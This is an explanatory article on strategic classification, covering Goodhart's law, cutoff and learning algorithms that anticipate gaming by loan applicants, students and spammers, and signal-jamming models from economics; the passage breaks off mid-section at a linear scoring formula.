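# Strategic classification: predictors designed to anticipate gaming

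## What goes wrong when people can change what a classifier measures?

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers and scoring rules whose designers expect people to change what the rule measures to get a better result. It lies between machine learning and game theory. In everyday examples from Podimata's March 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, borrowers open additional credit accounts before they apply for a loan, and college applicants retake standardized tests or switch schools to raise their class rank. The assessor is whoever publishes and applies the decision rule, and the candidate is whoever faces it and may respond. Research papers use many other names for the two, including Jury and Contestant, or learner and agent.

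### Learning from past cases

A classifier is a rule that puts each case into one of a few classes, usually two, such as accept or reject, or spam or legitimate mail. Its inputs are features, the measured attributes of a case, such as a test score, the number of open credit lines or the words in an email. The correct class for a case is its label. To build a classifier, an engineer gives a learning algorithm a training set of past cases with known labels, and the algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with few mistakes. The engineer then tries the rule on a test set of cases not used in training.

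Mistakes come in two kinds. A false positive is an unqualified candidate whom the assessor accepts, and a false negative is a qualified candidate whom the assessor rejects. (Spam researchers usually treat spam as the positive class, so for them a false positive is a good message in the junk folder.)

A low error rate on the test set is a reason to trust the rule only if future cases follow the same distribution as past ones, meaning that each combination of features and label appears about as often as before. The method doesn't require a feature to cause the label, as long as the correlation between them lasts.

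*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how easily a correlation can break down once a classifier relies on it. Studies have found a strong correlation between a student's success at school and the number of books in the parents' household. A school that trained an admissions rule on past students would therefore give the number of books some weight, correctly for those students. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the number matters can buy books that nobody will read. The school then admits children because their parents bought books. This happens even though the school's data were sound and its algorithm made no error, because using the rule changed how families behave, and the number of books no longer indicates what it did among past students.

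Engineers have long had methods for concept drift, the problem of data that shift over time. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) explains that these methods do not help much when people respond to each new classifier by changing what it measures, because the methods let the data change with time but not as a function of the classifier itself.

The same researchers measured how much damage the response can do. They trained a standard spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter weighs each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered. The researchers then simulated a sender who lost 1 point for each harmless word added to a message and gained 20 points for each message that got through. With up to 20 well-chosen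 words per message, all 481 got past the filter. A second filter, which the researchers designed around the sender's best choice of words, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The redesign helped less when the sender could swap words for synonyms. In that case the standard filter missed 408 spam messages and the redesigned one missed 164.

Those 2004 figures make the redesigned filter look somewhat better than it is, because its designers knew the sender's costs exactly and the simulated sender acted as if it still faced the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns adapting in the word-adding version, they never reached a stable state. Words that spammers borrowed from honest mail became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The words then stopped indicating spam, and spammers used them again. Hardt and colleagues later dropped the assumption that the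 designer knows the costs exactly. On review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was well off and the spammers gamed only a little.

### Goodhart's law

Economists had the same problem in monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 and studied whether incomes and interest rates reliably predict how much money people hold. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that British data up to 1970 showed a fairly stable relationship. The Bank used this result as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, since it implied that interest rates alone should be enough to control the money supply. The limits ended in 1971. Banks began to compete hard for deposits by offering better rates, and the broad measure of money grew far faster than the equation estimated from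 those data predicted. The equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Similar equations performed poorly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure almost always involved the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his paper there, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". In the standard wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, any regular statistical pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He means pressure from a policymaker who uses the pattern as a means of control.

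The British banks wanted deposits and were not trying to fool anyone. The old relationship broke down as a side effect, although critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy instead. Goodhart's law therefore covers more than gaming. Computer scientists usually have a narrower version in mind, which Hardt and colleagues word as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." Taken literally, this version would make every published classifier useless. It also doesn't specify how much accuracy is lost or what the loss depends on, which a theory of strategic classification has to explain.

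### Gaming, cost, best response and commitment

Gaming, or manipulation, means changing a feature without changing the quality it is meant to indicate. It need not involve cheating. Hardt and colleagues define it as the use of methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", bring an unintended advantage. The parents in their example really do own the books. Improvement means changing a feature by changing the underlying quality too. In Podimata's examples, a borrower who takes out more credit cards does not become more creditworthy, while a student who studies harder to reach an admission threshold becomes a better student. A single feature can reflect both gaming and improvement. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) mentions students who enroll in easier classes to raise their grade averages. An admissions officer who sees only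 the average cannot distinguish them from students who learned more. The basic model leaves out improvement by assuming that candidates can change their features but not their labels.

The manipulation cost limits gaming. It is whatever a candidate must give up to move from its true features to the features it shows. For the parents, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The manipulation cost can also be non-monetary. A spammer who deletes the link to a malicious website has a better chance of reaching the inbox, but the message is then worth much less to him.

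A candidate's best response is the change of features that brings the most benefit after cost, given the rule. Write x for the true features, x′ for the features the candidate shows, f(x′) for the value of the resulting decision and c(x, x′) for the cost of the change. The candidate then picks the x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

If keeping the same features costs nothing, a candidate whom the rule already accepts does nothing. Any other candidate finds the lowest-cost change that would secure acceptance, and makes it if the cost is less than acceptance is worth. Nobody changes more than necessary, so candidates who game tend to end up right at the boundary.

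All of this assumes that candidates know the rule and calculate correctly. Podimata acknowledges that full knowledge is far from realistic in most assessments, but keeps the assumption to find out what an assessor can achieve in the worst case.

Commitment is the assessor's ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it after seeing the data. A university that announces a cutoff, finds a suspicious number of applicants just above it and then raises the cutoff has not committed. Applicants who expect this will respond to the cutoff they predict instead of the published one. With commitment, the assessor first publishes a rule, and the candidates then best respond to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, and the assessor's best committed rule, given those responses, is the Stackelberg equilibrium. The assessor's score is its accuracy about the candidates' original features, before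 they changed them in response to the rule.

### From spam filters to school admissions

The field grew out of computer security. Dalvi and colleagues knew of no systematic approach before theirs, although fraud investigators, search engines and spam filterers had been fighting adaptive opponents for years. In their model, the designer moves last and adapts the filter to a sender who has already worked out how to beat the old one. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, reversed the order because real spammers can probe a filter before they write their messages. In their model, the designer commits to a filter, and the sender sees it and reacts. They also argued against assuming that the sender's every gain is the designer's loss. A fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants, and a designer who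 prepares for the worst imaginable sender will often be too pessimistic.

Hardt and colleagues extended the idea from criminals to students and job applicants, whose interests partly agree with the assessor's, since a good college and a good student both gain from the student's admission. Their paper, dated November 2015 and usually cited as 2016, named the field and gave an efficient algorithm for choosing a rule under certain kinds of cost. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) traces the field to both the 2011 and the 2016 paper, while Podimata credits Hardt and colleagues with introducing the problem. The set-up has hardly changed, and *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) still starts from a decision rule, a cost of manipulation and a best response. Researchers now also treat strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, a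 wider theory that covers any prediction that alters the data it is meant to predict, as *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) does.

### A cutoff at one half

To calculate the damage in a small example, suppose every candidate has a true score between 0 and 1. The scores are uniformly distributed, so a tenth of the candidates lie between 0.3 and 0.4, another tenth between 0.4 and 0.5, and so on. A candidate is qualified if their true score is 0.5 or above, so half are qualified. The assessor sees only the scores that candidates show, not their true scores. In the past, nobody had a reason to game the assessment, so shown scores matched true scores and a cutoff of 0.5 sorted everyone correctly.

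Now the assessor publishes that cutoff of 0.5. Acceptance is worth 1 to every candidate, and raising the shown score costs 4 per unit, so nobody raises a score by more than 0.25. A candidate with a true score of 0.4 needs another 0.1, which costs 0.4 and leaves a net gain of 0.6. At a true score of 0.3, the cost is 0.8 and the net gain is 0.2. A candidate at 0.25 would break even, and one at 0.2 doesn't raise the score because doing so would cost 1.2, more than acceptance is worth.

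| True score | Share of candidates | Best response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25% | Do nothing, since reaching 0.5 would cost more than 1 | Correct rejection |
| From 0.25 to just under 0.5 | 25% | Raise the shown score to 0.5 | False positive |
| 0.5 and above | 50% | Do nothing | Correct acceptance |

Every candidate at 0.25 or above is accepted. The assessor therefore accepts 75% of candidates when only 50% are qualified, so it wrongly accepts 25% of all candidates, and one in three of those it accepts is unqualified. There are no false negatives. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) gives a general reason why the only errors gaming causes are false positives. Accepting a qualified candidate is correct even if the candidate manipulated their features to be accepted.

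Accuracy has dropped from 100% to 75%, a serious loss but well short of the total collapse in the blunt version of Goodhart's law. Accepting everybody would be only 50% accurate. The cutoff remains informative because the cost of manipulation keeps out the quarter of candidates who are furthest from qualifying. The unqualified candidates who do get in spend an average of 0.5 each, half of what acceptance is worth to them, and the qualified spend nothing.

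The gaming is also visible in the assessor's records. No candidate shows a score between 0.25 and 0.5, and a quarter of all candidates show exactly 0.5. If the assessor rejected everyone at exactly 0.5, that would break the published rule, and next year's candidates would aim slightly higher.

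## How does a classifier that expects gaming choose its rule?

The assessor with the cutoff at one half can undo the damage by asking for more than it needs. At 4 per unit, no candidate in that example pays to raise a score by more than 0.25, so suppose the assessor publishes a cutoff of 0.75 instead. A candidate with a true score of 0.6 needs another 0.15, pays 0.6 and gets in. A candidate at 0.45 would need another 0.3, which costs 1.2, and so does nothing. The new cutoff accepts exactly the candidates with true scores of 0.5 or more, and accuracy goes back up from 75% to 100%. (A candidate at exactly 0.5 breaks even and, as before, counts as making the change.)

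A cutoff of 0.75 does better than any other. A cutoff t between 0.25 and 1 accepts everyone whose true score is at least t − 0.25, so the share of candidates it gets wrong is the distance between t and 0.75. At t = 0.6 the assessor wrongly accepts 15% of all candidates, and at t = 0.8 it wrongly rejects 5%.

The correction depends on knowing the manipulation cost. If raising a score actually costs 5 per unit, nobody raises theirs by more than 0.2, and the cutoff of 0.75 rejects qualified candidates between 0.5 and 0.55. If it costs only 2 per unit, everyone who starts at 0.25 or above is accepted, and the assessor again wrongly accepts a quarter of all candidates. Even if the assessor has the right cost, qualified candidates below 0.75 now have to game their scores to be accepted.

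### The general game

Hardt and colleagues state the problem for any set of features and any cost. Their game adds a distribution of how common each kind of candidate is, and a true classifier h that gives each candidate the correct label, +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The published rule f uses the same two labels. The assessor knows h, the distribution and the cost function c when it commits to f. The candidate then best responds by changing the true features x into x′. The assessor's payoff is the probability that f(x′) equals h(x). Knowing h doesn't make the task trivial, because the assessor sees only x′, not x.

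With labels of +1 and −1, moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a candidate makes a change only if it costs less than 2. In these units, the running example's cost doubles from 4 per unit to 8, and the furthest any candidate moves is still 0.25.

Hardt and colleagues call the highest accuracy that any rule can reach in this game the strategic maximum. It is 100% in the running example but can be far lower. In a second, more realistic version of the game, the assessor knows the cost function but not h or the distribution, and has a sample of past cases with correct labels, recorded before anyone had a reason to game. Hardt and colleagues count a learning algorithm as successful in this version if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule whose accuracy is within ε of the strategic maximum.

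### Why one cutoff is enough

The main positive result covers separable costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

Here c₁(x) is the value of the candidate's true features on some scale, and c₂(x′) is the value that the shown features require on it. In the simplest case both are the same function, such as the price of all the books in a house, and moving down the scale has zero cost. The definition also requires every value of c₁ to be a value of c₂, so that each candidate has an option with zero cost. Another case is a linear cost, which weights the change in each feature and adds the results, so that a decrease in one feature can offset an increase in another.

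Take any rule f, however complicated, and find the accepted set of features with the lowest c₂. Call that lowest value s. A candidate can get in if some accepted x′ costs less than 2 to reach, and the cheapest one to aim for is always the one at s. So the candidate gets in exactly when

c₁(x) > s − 2.

Any two rules with the same s accept the same people, however different the rules' shapes. The assessor can therefore replace f with the rule "accept if c₂(x′) is at least s" without changing who is accepted, so it only has to search for the best value of s rather than search through all possible rules.

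The same argument limits what the assessor can achieve, because its decisions end up depending on the true features only through c₁. If applicants can freely change everything on a school's application form except the number of books, the school can do no better than sort children by books, and the strategic maximum is limited by how well the number of books predicts ability.

### The algorithm step by step

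The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues takes m past cases and a description of the cost function, and finds the cutoff as follows:

1. For each past case, compute its position on the cost scale, t = c₁(x).
2. Find the highest cutoff that this case could still meet, which is the largest value of c₂ between t and t + 2. Add one more option, an infinite cutoff that rejects everyone.
3. For each of these m + 1 cutoffs s, predict that every past case at s − 2 or above will get in, and count how often the prediction disagrees with the correct label.
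4. Choose the cutoff with the fewest mistakes and publish the rule "accept if c₂(x′) is at least s".

Only these m + 1 cutoffs need testing, because the number of mistakes changes only when the cutoff passes the limit of some past case.

Suppose the assessor in the running example has five past cases. Three unqualified candidates scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.45, and two qualified ones scored 0.55 and 0.8. Multiplying each score by the cost of 8 per unit gives their positions on the cost scale, which are 1.6, 3.2, 3.6, 4.4 and 6.4.

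| Cutoff on the cost scale | As a score | True scores that get in | Mistakes in five cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.45 | 0.2 and above | 3 |
| 5.2 | 0.65 | 0.4 and above | 2 |
| 5.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 and above | 1 |
| 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.55 and above | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 and above | 1 |
| Infinite | None | Nobody | 2 |

The algorithm publishes a cutoff of 0.8, which misclassifies the 5% of all candidates whose true scores are between 0.5 and 0.55. More past cases would narrow the gap between the highest-scoring unqualified case and the lowest-scoring qualified one, and the cutoff would approach 0.75.

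For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that m cases are enough when

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

By the formula, an assessor needs about 400,000 cases to come within 10 percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% probability. This is a worst-case guarantee, and an assessor would usually need far fewer. The formula does not include the true classifier h. The assessor only has to place a cutoff, even if h is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn from ungamed data. An assessor needs more cases to reuse the same records for many questions, as when a school first predicts grades and later looks for basketball players. The number rises with the variety of the questions.

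### Costs that make the best rule hard to find

Many costs are not separable. For example, a candidate may choose the lowest-cost of k ways to change features, so that the cost is the minimum of k separable costs. The assessor can then consider only rules that require a candidate to pass k cutoffs. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case, but its running time grows like m to the power k. Any cost function on a finite population fits this description if k is large enough, but the algorithm is of little use when k is in the thousands.

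For general costs, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it could also be used to solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. This holds even if the assessor knows every correct label, and even if the cost behaves like an ordinary distance.

The proof turns 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about whom to accept. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three options of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false", and the problem is to decide whether one can pick an option from every clause without contradiction. The proof represents each option as a group of unqualified candidates and each pair of clauses as a group of qualified ones. It adds a small linking group for every two compatible options from different clauses. Moving between neighbouring groups has a cost of 1.5, and any other move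 has a cost of 2.5, so candidates move only to neighbouring groups.

The assessor wants to accept the qualified groups, but each borders one huge unqualified group, which would also get in. If it accepts a linking group instead, the qualified candidates next to that group can get in, but so can the two unqualified option groups on its other side. Hardt and colleagues choose the group sizes so that the gains outweigh the losses only if the linking groups keep sharing the same options, one per clause. That is possible exactly when the formula has a solution, so finding the best rule would also solve 3SAT.

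The theorem rules out efficient algorithms that come within a certain margin of the strategic maximum, where the margin shrinks as the population grows. It leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could always come within a fixed margin, such as one percentage point.

### The spam experiment and its rerun

In 2015, Hardt and colleagues ran the Apontador test on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam. They used the 15 most informative of the 60 features and gave each one of three cost levels. Some features were hard to raise, such as the reviewer's number of followers. Others were hard to lower, such as the number of web links. The rest were easy to raise, such as the number of words. They call the exact cost values rather arbitrary.

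The standard classifier their algorithm beat was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each feature a weight and accepts cases whose weighted total is high enough. The costs assumed by their algorithm left out a term in the simulated spammers' true cost, for the squared distance moved, and random noise distorted the rest. A hybrid that mixed the SVM's weights into the assumed costs often did better than either, because it kept more of the SVM's accuracy when spammers gamed little.

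*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) reports a less favourable rerun on the same data, with the same kind of mixed cost. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 81% without gaming to about 54% with it, where guessing would give 50%. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% when the squared-distance term was close to zero, but quickly dropped to 50% as the term gained weight. How well the algorithm tolerates a wrong cost function therefore seems to depend on the set-up. Both experiments simulated the spammers' responses, so neither shows which cost function real spammers have.

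### How many examples gaming adds

Learning theorists measure the richness of a class of rules by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that rules from the class can label in every possible combination. Cutoffs on a line have a VC dimension of 1 because a cutoff can accept or reject any single point, but of two points it can never accept only the lower one. A class is learnable in the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to that dimension.

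When candidates are strategic, each published rule produces an effective rule, which maps a candidate's original x to the decision made after the candidate has responded. The VC dimension of the effective rules may differ from that of the published ones. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021) named the VC dimension of the effective rules the strategic VC dimension and proved that it governs the number of examples needed, as the ordinary VC dimension does without gaming. For separable costs it is at most 2, whatever class of rules the assessor starts from, which explains why one cutoff was so easy to learn. If a given change costs everyone the same, it is at most n + 1 for linear rules on n features, no more than without gaming. If costs differ between candidates, it can be infinite with only two features.

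Their model also allows candidates to want different outcomes. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some people wanted to qualify for a test, while others wanted not to because they feared losing income. For linear rules, these differing preferences don't increase the number of examples needed for learning, but they can make finding the rule NP-hard.

*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the cost function with a list of the moves open to each candidate. If no candidate has more than k possible moves, a class with VC dimension d has a strategic VC dimension of at most roughly d log k, so every learnable class stays learnable in this setting. The bound grows slowly with k, since going from 10 possible moves to 1,000 only triples the logarithm.

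The bound is useless when candidates can change a score by any amount, because k is then infinite. In *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) looked for a learnable class that gaming makes unlearnable under ordinary distance costs, found none and conjectured that none exists. They did find classes that are unlearnable without gaming and become trivial with it. In May 2026, Filmus, Moran, Rosenfeld and colleagues refuted the conjecture in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, using a class of rules on the real line. The class has a VC dimension of 1, but its strategic VC dimension is infinite however short the distance that candidates can move.

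In a small version of the construction, each subset S of the numbers 1 to n has one rule, which accepts only a few isolated points. The decimal digits of those points encode S. For S = {1, 3}, the rule accepts 1.101 and 3.101, with a 1 in the first and third decimal places. For S = {1, 2}, it accepts 1.11 and 2.11. No two rules accept the same point, so the class cannot label any two points in all four possible ways, and its VC dimension is 1.

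Suppose candidates can move by up to one third, and consider n candidates at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on. The candidate at 1⅓ can reach 1.101 or 1.11 but nothing near 2, so it is accepted exactly when S contains 1. The same holds for the others, and since there is a rule for every subset, the n candidates can receive every combination of labels. Candidates can reach a nearby accepted point whatever its decimals, so the decimals no longer keep the rules apart, and a class with one degree of freedom becomes one with n. The full construction does this for every n and every movement distance at once.

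Nobody would use such rules to assess loans. Filmus and colleagues show that the number of examples needed stays finite if formulas with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the rules and the possible moves. Linear rules, decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions qualify, as do most standard distances. For the broadest group, the theorem gives no explicit figure for the number of examples.

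### Learning from one candidate at a time

So far the assessor has had ungamed records, but a lender that updates its rule as applications come in may have none. In the online version, the assessor publishes a rule, one candidate responds, and the assessor sees the features the candidate presents and later the correct label. It may then change the rule for the next candidate. The assessor wants to limit its total number of mistakes, even on the worst possible sequence of candidates.

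When there is no gaming and one rule in a known set is perfect, the halving algorithm works well. It follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistake so far. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half the remaining rules drop out, so with 1,000 rules it makes at most 9 mistakes.

When candidates can game the rule, an assessor that follows the majority vote of its possible rules can repeat the same mistake forever. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) give an example in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*. It has one central set of features and several outer ones, each reachable from the centre. For each outer point, there is one rule that accepts only that point. Suppose a qualified candidate arrives at the centre. Any single rule would classify this candidate correctly, because the candidate would move to the point the rule accepts. But no point is accepted by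 a majority of the rules, so the majority vote rejects every point, and the candidate stays put and is wrongly rejected. The assessor can't eliminate any rule after this mistake, because each one would have been right, so it makes the same mistake each time such a candidate arrives.

Ahmadi and colleagues repair the algorithm by lowering the share of remaining rules that must accept a point before the algorithm does. If each candidate has at most k possible moves, that share is 1/(k + 2). After a wrong acceptance, the algorithm drops the rules that accept the shown features. After a wrong rejection, it drops the rules that reject those features and everything reachable from them. Each mistake removes at least 1/(k + 2) of the remaining rules but never the perfect one, so the algorithm makes at most (k + 2) ln N mistakes. With 1,000 rules and 10 possible moves, the limit is 82 mistakes instead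 of 9. Some dependence on k is unavoidable, since any algorithm that doesn't randomise can be forced to make at least k − 1 mistakes.

Much of this comes from the assessor not seeing candidates' true features. Cohen and colleagues show that the number of mistakes grows with k if the assessor sees only the features candidates choose to show, but only with log k if it sees the true features before choosing each rule.

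Randomising can help, but the assessor does better by revealing the drawn rule before the candidate responds than by keeping it secret. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the candidate knows only the probabilities when responding, the assessor's mistakes can still be a multiple of k times those of the best fixed rule. If the candidate sees the drawn rule first, the excess over the best fixed rule, called regret, shrinks towards zero as a share of all decisions.

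*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* improved these results in 2026 for the version with a revealed draw. Its algorithms occasionally accept everyone. Nobody games a rule that accepts everyone, so in those rounds the assessor sees true features and can check all its rules at once. When no rule is perfect, the regret over T candidates with N rules grows like √(T log N), the best possible rate even without gaming. Ignoring constants, this gives about 260 extra mistakes for 10,000 candidates and 1,000 rules, compared with about 2,000 under the best earlier bound. To achieve this, the assessor uses the accept-everyone rule on about 2.6% of candidates, which a lender may find expensive. The paper also proves that an assessor that uses only its original N rules cannot always reach this rate.

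When a perfect rule exists, randomising helps only for a while. For the simplest classes, the paper's lower bound shows that after about k² candidates, where k is the number of possible moves, a randomised assessor can again be forced into a number of mistakes proportional to k. With 100 possible moves, this happens after about 10,000 candidates.

### Training by gradient descent

Most classifiers in use come from gradient descent, which changes a rule's parameters in small steps that reduce the error on the training data. To prepare for gaming, one would compute each candidate's best response to the current rule, measure the error on the changed features, and adjust the parameters. This is difficult because a tiny shift in the boundary can make gaming no longer worthwhile for a candidate, so their best response changes abruptly, and an abrupt change has no useful gradient.

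Levanon and Rosenfeld avoided this problem in 2021 by replacing the sharp step from rejection to acceptance with a smooth curve. The simulated candidates then respond gradually, and the training procedure can calculate how their responses change with the rule. On the Apontador data, this restored accuracy to about 80%, close to the 81% achieved without gaming, once the squared-distance term had a weight of at least 0.2. On records of firms in financial distress, a neural network trained this way beat one trained without regard to gaming by roughly 15 percentage points.

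In another test, on artificial data, the assessor's estimate of the costs was four times too high. Training on the wrong estimate gave 74% accuracy, training for the worst case within a range around it gave 91%, and training on the true costs gave nearly 100%.

The method works only if the rule is linear in the features that candidates can change. The follow-up by the same two researchers, *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022), introduced a measure of error for training rules without computing best responses, but this too is for linear rules.

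For neural networks in general, even finding the candidate's best response is difficult. An older shortcut has the simulated candidate maximise the network's raw score minus the cost of changing its features. Such a candidate may go further past the boundary than it needs to, or stop short of a boundary it could have crossed. In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) instead look for the lowest-cost change that gets the candidate accepted, provided the cost does not exceed what acceptance is worth. They solve this using the Lagrangian dual, a standard technique for constrained problems.

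Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, trained ordinary neural networks on nine datasets and counted how many cases each method could move across the boundary at an acceptable cost. The new method found more than the older one on eight of the nine datasets. It found 12.8% rather than 0.4% on a dataset of bank customers, and 21% rather than 5% on a credit dataset. The researchers checked that every change crossed the boundary and was worth its cost, so the higher counts are closer to the truth, and tests that relied on the older method will have made networks look harder to game than they were.

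Training against the better responses has brought smaller gains. The 2026 paper's main method accounts for how candidates' responses shift as the network changes. It had the highest accuracy under gaming on six of the nine datasets and tied on a seventh. The median improvement over ignoring gaming was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was about 5. On one dataset, a simpler variant that uses the new responses but ignores how they shift reached 86% accuracy, while the main method reached 64%. This suggests the training often stops well short of the best available rule. The experiments used only small networks with two hidden layers.

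### What curved boundaries cannot do

Gaming changes which boundaries are possible, so better training would not remove every difficulty. When the boundary is a straight line and candidates will move up to a straight-line distance r to reach it, everyone within reach moves straight towards it. The effective boundary is the same line shifted by r, and the assessor can correct for this by moving the line r in the opposite direction. The cutoff of 0.75 does this in one dimension.

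Gaming also changes the shape of curved boundaries. If the assessor accepts only candidates inside a circle of radius R, everyone within r of the circle moves in, and the effective circle has radius R + r. So no rule can produce an effective circle with a radius smaller than r. A circular pocket of rejected candidates shrinks by r, and disappears if its radius is less than r. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld work this out for general curves and conclude that neural networks, which can approximate practically any boundary when no one games the rule, lose that ability once candidates respond.

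Gaming can leave the assessor with no rule more accurate than rejecting everyone. Suppose that in the running example only candidates with true scores between 0.4 and 0.5 are qualified, a tenth of the total, and that candidates can lower their scores as easily as raise them. A rule that accepts only this band would be perfect if nobody gamed it. But when candidates do, accepting any score also lets in everyone within 0.25 of it, so every rule that admits some qualified candidates admits more unqualified ones. Rejecting everyone is 90% accurate, but it identifies none of the qualified candidates. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that such cases exist with any number of features. In their simulations with less extreme data, the highest accuracy that any rule could reach fell as candidates became able to move further. The best curved rules still clearly outperformed the best straight ones when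 the two classes were heavily mixed.

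## Does anticipating manipulation recover the truth, or is information lost?

The cutoff of 0.75 in the running example restores full accuracy because raising a score costs every candidate the same 4 per unit. Suppose instead that it costs half the candidates 2 per unit and the other half 8, and the assessor can't tell the two groups apart. The first group will raise their scores by up to 0.5, and the second by at most 0.125. A cutoff of 0.75 then accepts candidates in the first group whose true scores are at least 0.25, but requires true scores of at least 0.625 in the second, so the assessor gets 18.75% of all candidates wrong. Any other cutoff between 0.625 and 1 changes the mix of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections but not their total, and lower cutoffs produce more errors.

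The assessor in this example knows both costs and how common each is, but not which one applies to a particular candidate. Whether anticipating manipulation recovers the truth therefore depends largely on gaming ability, meaning how far a candidate will shift its features for a given incentive, and on whether that ability varies among candidates.

### Signal jamming

If all candidates inflate their scores by the same amount, the assessor can subtract that amount and learn as much as if nobody had gamed the scores. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, proves this for scores that combine any number of features. But the candidates can't stop inflating even though it no longer fools anyone, a situation economists call signal jamming.

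*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) studies a manager whose ability employers learn only by watching performance. No contract ties pay to results, but next year's wage depends on how able the manager seems, so the manager has a reason to work harder this year. In a simple two-period version, neither side knows the manager's ability at first, and output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers subtract the effort they expect from output, then move their estimate of ability a fraction s of the way toward the result. One more unit of effort therefore raises the next wage by s, however much effort employers expect. If effort e costs e²/2, every manager chooses e = s.

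With s = 0.5, each manager puts in 0.5 units of effort at a cost of 0.125. Employers subtract 0.5, and their estimates are as accurate as if nobody had made an effort. A manager who stops alone saves 0.125, but output falls by 0.5. Employers still subtract 0.5, so they lower their estimate of this manager's ability by 0.25, and the manager ends up 0.125 worse off. If all managers agreed to stop, each would have a reason to start again, because an extra unit of effort would still earn 0.5. To solve this, employers would have to make wages depend less on performance. Promising not to subtract anything would leave the reward for extra effort unchanged.

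The effort in Holmstrom's model produces output, whereas effort spent on gaming produces nothing the assessor wants. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the model, but the results stay qualitatively the same.

The term "signal jamming" comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*. In their model, a new firm is unsure how profitable it will be and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market. An established competitor tries to lower that profit, for instance by cutting its own price. The new firm expects this and allows for it. The competitor still has to cut its price, because otherwise the new firm would see higher profit than it expected and stay.

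Subtracting the expected manipulation doesn't recover the truth if the manipulator can make a good case look exactly like a bad one. In *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing*, Rasmusen (1997) points out that the established firm in the original model doesn't know the size of the market either. Rasmusen instead assumes that the firm does know, and that it can lower its profits in a large market to match those in a small one. A rival that sees low profits then can't tell which kind of market it is, and if small markets are common enough, it stays out of large ones too.

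Subtraction also requires the observer to know how large the distortion is. *Predatory Pricing* (Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, 2000) gives an example from the American coffee trade. In 1971 Procter & Gamble began test-marketing its Folger brand in a few eastern cities. General Foods, whose Maxwell House brand dominated there, cut its price in those cities below average variable cost, and in Syracuse kept it that low for seven of nine quarters. Even if Procter & Gamble knew that these prices couldn't last, it couldn't work out how many people would have bought Folger at normal prices. Procter & Gamble took eight years to complete its expansion in the East. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed the case against General Foods in 1984, finding that the company lacked market power, so the episode illustrates the mechanism but is not a proven case of predation.

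People may also subtract the wrong amount for manipulation. In the laboratory experiment in *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, incumbents jammed more when future rounds mattered more, as the theory predicts. But entrants stayed out by mistake when the incumbent had not jammed.

### A model of hidden gaming ability

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse what happens when gaming ability varies and the assessor can't see it. Each candidate has a quality q, which the assessor wants to estimate, and a gaming ability g. For a website, q might be its relevance to a search and g its owner's skill at search engine optimisation. For a student, q might be preparation for college and g access to coaching for the test. The assessor sees only the shown score x and commits to a linear rule for the decision y, such as a search ranking or the size of a scholarship:

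y = w·x + w₀.

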